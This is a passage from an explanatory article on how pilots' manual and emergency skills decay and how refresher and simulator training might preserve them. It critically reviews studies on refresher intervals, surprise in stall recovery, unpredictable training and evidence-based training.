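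*What should I do now?* describes two small trials in the chemical industry. In one, 24 trainee technicians made fewer errors and responded faster after practising emergencies in virtual reality. In the other, 45 people showed more teamwork skills after three short sessions at work. These results are encouraging, but the trainees were still learning the job, so some of their improvement may be new skill rather than recovered skill.

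### How often should people train?

No schedule for refresher training has strong evidence behind it. Frank and Kluge tested novices over a few weeks and warn against applying their results to intervals of months or years. *Procedural skill retention and decay* points out that most studies in the older reviews of skill decay also covered short intervals.

Leonidov, of VietJet Air, has proposed a training schedule for pilots. Every three months, they would practise basic hand flying in a simulator without the autopilot or flight director. Once a year, they would practise stalls, upsets and a complete failure of the automation. Other exercises, once or twice a year, would cover navigating without a moving map and planning a descent without the computer. Pilots would also fly by hand on ordinary flights and receive individual feedback based on flight data. Leonidov presents no trial of the schedule.

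Leonidov justifies the intervals with a simple model in which people lose the same fraction of their remaining skill every month:

R(t) = R(0) × e^(−λt)

R(0) is the skill at the end of training, R(t) is what remains after t months without practice, and λ is the rate of decay. If the skill must stay at 80% or more of its original level, the longest acceptable interval is:

Δt = ln(1 ÷ 0.8) ÷ λ

For cognitive skills, Leonidov cites a loss of about 30% in four months but then uses 50% in the calculation. The choice makes a large difference:

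| Assumption | λ per month | Months until skill falls to 80% | Skill left after three months |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hand control | 0.05 | 4.5 | 86% |
| Cognitive skill, 30% lost in four months | 0.089 | 2.5 | 77% |
| Cognitive skill, 50% lost in four months | 0.173 | 1.3 | 59% |

Training every three months would keep hand control above the threshold, but not cognitive skill, even with the smaller loss. Leonidov accepts that cognitive skills would need attention about once a month under this model, which airlines may find impractical, and hopes that classroom exercises and hand flying on ordinary flights will fill the gap. Elsewhere in the article, however, Leonidov recommends intervals of 2.5 to 3 months for the same rate of decay that gives 1.3 months in the formula.

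The data behind the model are a bigger problem. Leonidov attributes the 30% loss to the 747 study by Casner and colleagues, but they tested working pilots only once, so they couldn't have measured a loss over four months. The model also assumes that each session fully restores the skill, but the waste-water experiments suggest that a short refresher may not. The cost is also uncertain, because Leonidov expects to add perhaps one simulator session a year, but the article describes the traditional arrangement as an annual check and proposes quarterly sessions.

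An airline could better estimate how often pilots need refreshers by randomly assigning each pilot to a three-, six- or twelve-month interval. The first exercise of each session would give the most useful score, because people relearn quickly and later attempts would hide much of the skill loss. Scoring hand control and navigation separately would show whether the two skills need different intervals.

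### Familiar emergencies in an unfamiliar form

A pilot can know how to handle an emergency and still fail to recognise it. Steve Casner and Richard Geven, who also worked on the 747 skills study, tested this with Kent Williams in an experiment published in 2013. According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, they gave 18 working 747 pilots emergencies in the same form as in their training, and all 18 responded correctly. When the same emergencies appeared in unfamiliar forms, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors.

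The emergencies were a stall, an engine failure on take-off and low-level wind shear (a sudden change in the wind near the ground). *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* adds that pilots responded more slowly to the surprising events and followed the procedures less well.

Skill decay doesn't explain these errors well, since the pilots had shown that they could still perform the responses. Geven attributes the errors to drills that leave out recognition. If pilots know that the next exercise is an engine failure, they practise the response but not figuring out what has gone wrong. They may never have learned to do that, in which case repeating the same drill more often wouldn't help. Casner's advice was to "change it up and sometimes take them by surprise".

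The co-pilots of Air France 447 may have had trouble applying their recent practice with unreliable airspeed to the failure over the Atlantic, because the two situations looked so different.

However, the experiment can't show that surprise itself caused the errors. Annemarie Landman and colleagues later pointed out that the researchers did not report checking how surprised the pilots were. An emergency in an unfamiliar form may also give less obvious clues, so it could be harder to diagnose even for a pilot who expects trouble.

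### The same stall, with and without warning

Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, used the same stall twice to separate surprise from the difficulty of the emergency. The 20 airline pilots, who averaged almost 7,000 flight hours, first had a briefing on stall recovery and practised eight upsets in a simulator, four of them stalls, with feedback from an instructor.

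In the expected version of the test, the researchers told the pilots that they would stall on crossing a landmark. In the surprise version, they led the pilots to believe that the stall exercises were over and that a new part of the experiment, on misleading sensations of movement, had begun. Just as the stall started, they asked each pilot to look down and rate their motion sickness on a scale beside the throttles. In both versions, a sudden tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds while the simulator secretly trimmed the nose up. Half the pilots had the expected stall first and the other half had the surprise, so practice during the test can't explain the difference.

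| Step in the recovery | Expected stall | Surprise stall |
|---|---:|---:|
| Disconnected autothrust early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Began by lowering the nose | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Lowered the nose enough and raised it gently | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used trim to help lower the nose | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Overall, pilots met 58% of the criteria when they expected the stall and 25% when they didn't. No pilot did better when surprised. All four differences were statistically significant. The pilots had practised the recovery earlier in the same session, so a long gap since training can't explain the result.

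Landman and colleagues distinguish surprise, a mismatch between what people expect and what they perceive, from startle, a physical reaction to something sudden or threatening. A surprised pilot has to abandon one understanding of the situation and build another before choosing a response. One participant reported having to "switch" from a different mental picture. The pilots rated their surprise at 8.4 out of 10 in the surprise version and 1.4 in the other, but their anxiety was not significantly higher. On a real flight, fear could make the problem worse. According to a study for EASA, startled or surprised pilots may abandon well-learned procedures and do the first thing that comes to mind.

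The practical harm was smaller than it looks in the table. Every pilot recovered, and none came close to a critical safety limit. They lost an average of 1,693 feet in the surprise stall and 1,508 feet in the expected one. They took 4.1 seconds to first respond to the surprise stall, compared with 2.0 for the expected one, but some of that delay came from having to look away from the instruments. The scoring was also strict enough that a pilot could miss a criterion by moving the controls before disconnecting autothrust.

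Even when they expected the stall, and after a recent briefing and several practice runs, half the pilots didn't lower the nose correctly throughout the recovery. Pilots had similar trouble in one scenario of *Evaluation of Stall Models for Training*, a study published by the FAA. Fewer than a quarter of the airline pilots strictly followed the stall recovery procedure from their briefing, and fewer than half kept the nose-down input until the stall warning stopped. A single short session is evidently not enough for pilots to perform this procedure reliably.

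### Does unpredictable training work better?

Several of the same researchers tested a possible remedy the following year. They divided 20 airline pilots into two equal groups and had them fly an unfamiliar light twin-engine propeller aircraft in a simulator. Both groups practised the same kinds of failure, an engine that lost power and a rudder that stopped working, in 14 short runs.

The control group knew before each run what would fail and mostly repeated identical exercises. The other group knew only that something would fail on the first run of each pair. The failures it faced also came in mixed order, with changes in timing, wind and the side affected. This group took longer to identify the problems, as one would expect.

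The researchers then put everyone in a new situation that required the same principles. The right engine began to fail during the take-off run and lost most of its power within 20 seconds. The rudder later lost most of its effect. A pilot who slowed down too much while using high power on the good engine could no longer keep the wings level.

Nine of the ten pilots with unpredictable training landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten in the control group. Of the other eight in the control group, four lost control and four landed elsewhere. If the training made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear in only about one in 180 such experiments. The pilots with unpredictable training also used less power at the critical speed (19% of the maximum, compared with 56%), which suggests that they understood the problem better.

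The benefit didn't extend to an unrelated fault. When the airspeed indicator gradually went wrong, the groups took similar times to identify it (118 seconds for the unpredictable group and 136 for the control group). Varied training therefore seems to help pilots apply what they have practised to new situations, but there is no sign that it helps them handle surprises in general, so an airline would still have to choose which principles to teach.

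The researchers also tested everyone on the same day they practiced, so the results don't show whether the advantage lasts. Three pilots in the unpredictable group lost control of the bank during practice, which may have taught them something useful, but the difference in landings remained statistically significant when they were excluded.

How pilots enter a stall in training may also matter. In an experiment described by Landman (2023), one group brought on the stall themselves and experienced it developing, while another had to recover immediately from a paused simulation. In a later surprise test, the first group lowered the nose less aggressively but felt more time pressure. They also recognised the signs of a stall better, though the difference was not quite statistically significant. The usual rule is to recover at once, so instructors would have to make clear that letting a stall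 develop is only for training.

### What a simulator leaves out

Simulators are least realistic in some of the situations that pilots can't safely practise anywhere else. Engineers normally check a simulator's behaviour against the real aircraft's, but *Evaluation of Stall Models for Training* notes that data on full stalls may be hard to obtain. The alternative is to combine computer calculations, wind-tunnel tests and expert opinion. For stalls at high altitude, wind-tunnel work has proved at least as important as flight tests, according to a conference presentation reported by the Flight Safety Foundation.

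Such a model can still teach a pilot to lower the nose, but it gives less assurance that the real aircraft will shake, roll and respond the same way. Limited simulator motion can also make training less realistic. The simulator that Landman and colleagues used in 2017 could work as a centrifuge, but they didn't use it to reproduce the forces pilots would feel in a real recovery.

Training for spatial disorientation, in which a pilot has a false sense of the aircraft's position or movement, also has limits. Pilots interviewed for *Findings from interviews with pilots on spatial disorientation* said training had been useful, especially after classroom teaching. But ground simulators can't properly reproduce many of the bodily sensations involved, or the experience of being disoriented without knowing it. The paper concludes that the training helps pilots anticipate disorientation but has little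 or no effect on how they recognise it or recover from it.

Instructors can recreate some of the weather, traffic and fatigue of real flying in a simulator. They can add wind and cloud, play a busy controller, or hold a session at night, as the Munich researchers did. It is harder to recreate a normal flight after months in which nothing has gone wrong. Pilots taking a simulator check know that something will probably fail, so they are likely to watch for it. Landman and colleagues needed an elaborate deception to remove that expectation, and an airline couldn't use the same trick on the same pilots every year.

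### What a good check result shows

Trainees can pass a test at the end of training and still lose the skill soon afterwards. By the end of the course, all the students in Frank and Kluge's analysis had produced at least 200 litres of purified gas in the first and third experiments, or 100 in the second. Two weeks later, those without a refresher produced an average of 83, 19 and 44 litres in the three experiments respectively. Experienced pilots shouldn't forget nearly as fast, but the same problem can arise over a longer period. When a pilot passes a check after two days of practice, examiners can't tell from the result whether the skill will last or fade within months.

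Checks may also include too little manual flying to reveal weak skills. Leonidov writes that hand flying is usually only a brief part of a larger exercise, and that many line checks concentrate on teamwork and standard procedures. A pilot who is weak at raw-data flying could still do well overall because the examiner saw so little of it.

Compulsory exercises leave little time for more hand flying, so varying the exercises may be an easier improvement. In the experiment with the twin-engine propeller aircraft, both groups flew for an average of about 30 minutes during practice, with no significant difference. Their training differed only in the order and details of the exercises and in what the pilots knew beforehand. But a surprise is hard to repeat once pilots tell their colleagues about it.

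Inconsistent grading also makes it harder to track a pilot from one check to the next, though it isn't inevitable. Ebbatson's two examiners nearly always agreed, but they were judging one exercise on a single scale. Judging teamwork or awareness in different scenarios is harder. An airline can reduce inconsistency by having two examiners grade some of the same recordings.

### Choosing exercises from operational data

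Evidence-based training is meant to make better use of limited simulator time. An airline studies accidents, incidents, recorded flight data and training results to see which situations cause trouble, then gives those situations more attention instead of repeating a fixed list of failures. It grades pilots on broad abilities, such as manual control and problem solving, and not only on whether they completed each manoeuvre. Landman and colleagues note that ICAO's 2013 manual on the method recommends varying the type and timing of events.

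The experiments on surprise support that recommendation, but they don't show that the whole method preserves manual skill. Much of the method's value depends on its data, and routine flight data come mostly from flights with the autopilot on. These data can reveal unstable approaches or hard landings, but not mistakes in skills a pilot never uses, such as navigating by radio beacon. An airline that relied only on these data could give less training time to the skills that pilots use least.

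Data can also show that a problem exists without showing its cause. Sunjoo Advani, quoted by Halldale, describes safety departments that report hard landings to the training department and ask it to fix them, even though the trainers don't know why the landings are hard. Poor hand control, a late decision to take over and a gusty month could all produce the same numbers, and more practice would help with only some of them.

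As the 2025 paper to the ICAO Assembly pointed out, competency-based training also hasn't been tested against conventional training in a trial. To find out whether evidence-based training protects manual skill, researchers could randomly assign pilots at one airline to the new programme or the old one for two or three years. Both groups would fly the same raw-data approach and diagnose the same unfamiliar instrument fault at the start and the end, and assessors would score the recordings without knowing which training each pilot had received. Comparing the programmes' own average grades wouldn't answer the question, because they grade different exercises in different ways.

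### Can simulator sessions replace practice on ordinary flights?

Under present schedules, simulator sessions give pilots too little practice in ordinary hand control to replace manual flying in line operations. Pilots in IATA's survey typically flew manually for about 30 minutes in a refresher session, so two sessions a year would give them an hour. By the earlier rough estimate, the long-haul pilots in Munich got between two and three hours a year from their few landings, and they still flew less precisely than short-haul colleagues who got more than that in three months.

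More simulator time could narrow the gap, and it may already have helped the short-haul first officers in Munich. But the researchers also tested them in a simulator, so the results are limited evidence of how well the benefit carries over to an aircraft. To compare the two kinds of practice directly, researchers could give two groups of pilots the same number of minutes of raw-data flying, one in the simulator and one on ordinary flights, and then test both groups in both the simulator and real aircraft.

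Ordinary flights can't replace simulator training, because hand flying a routine approach gives pilots no practice at recovering from a stall or diagnosing a false airspeed reading. Where airlines restrict hand flying, pilots may also get nearly all their raw-data practice in the simulator.

Navigation and planning fall between the two. Pilots can practise descent estimates on every flight at little risk, but most will need a simulator to practise navigating with the computer and map switched off. A useful session would begin well before the final approach and give no warning of which system will fail, so that pilots have to notice the failure and work out their position before their flying is tested.
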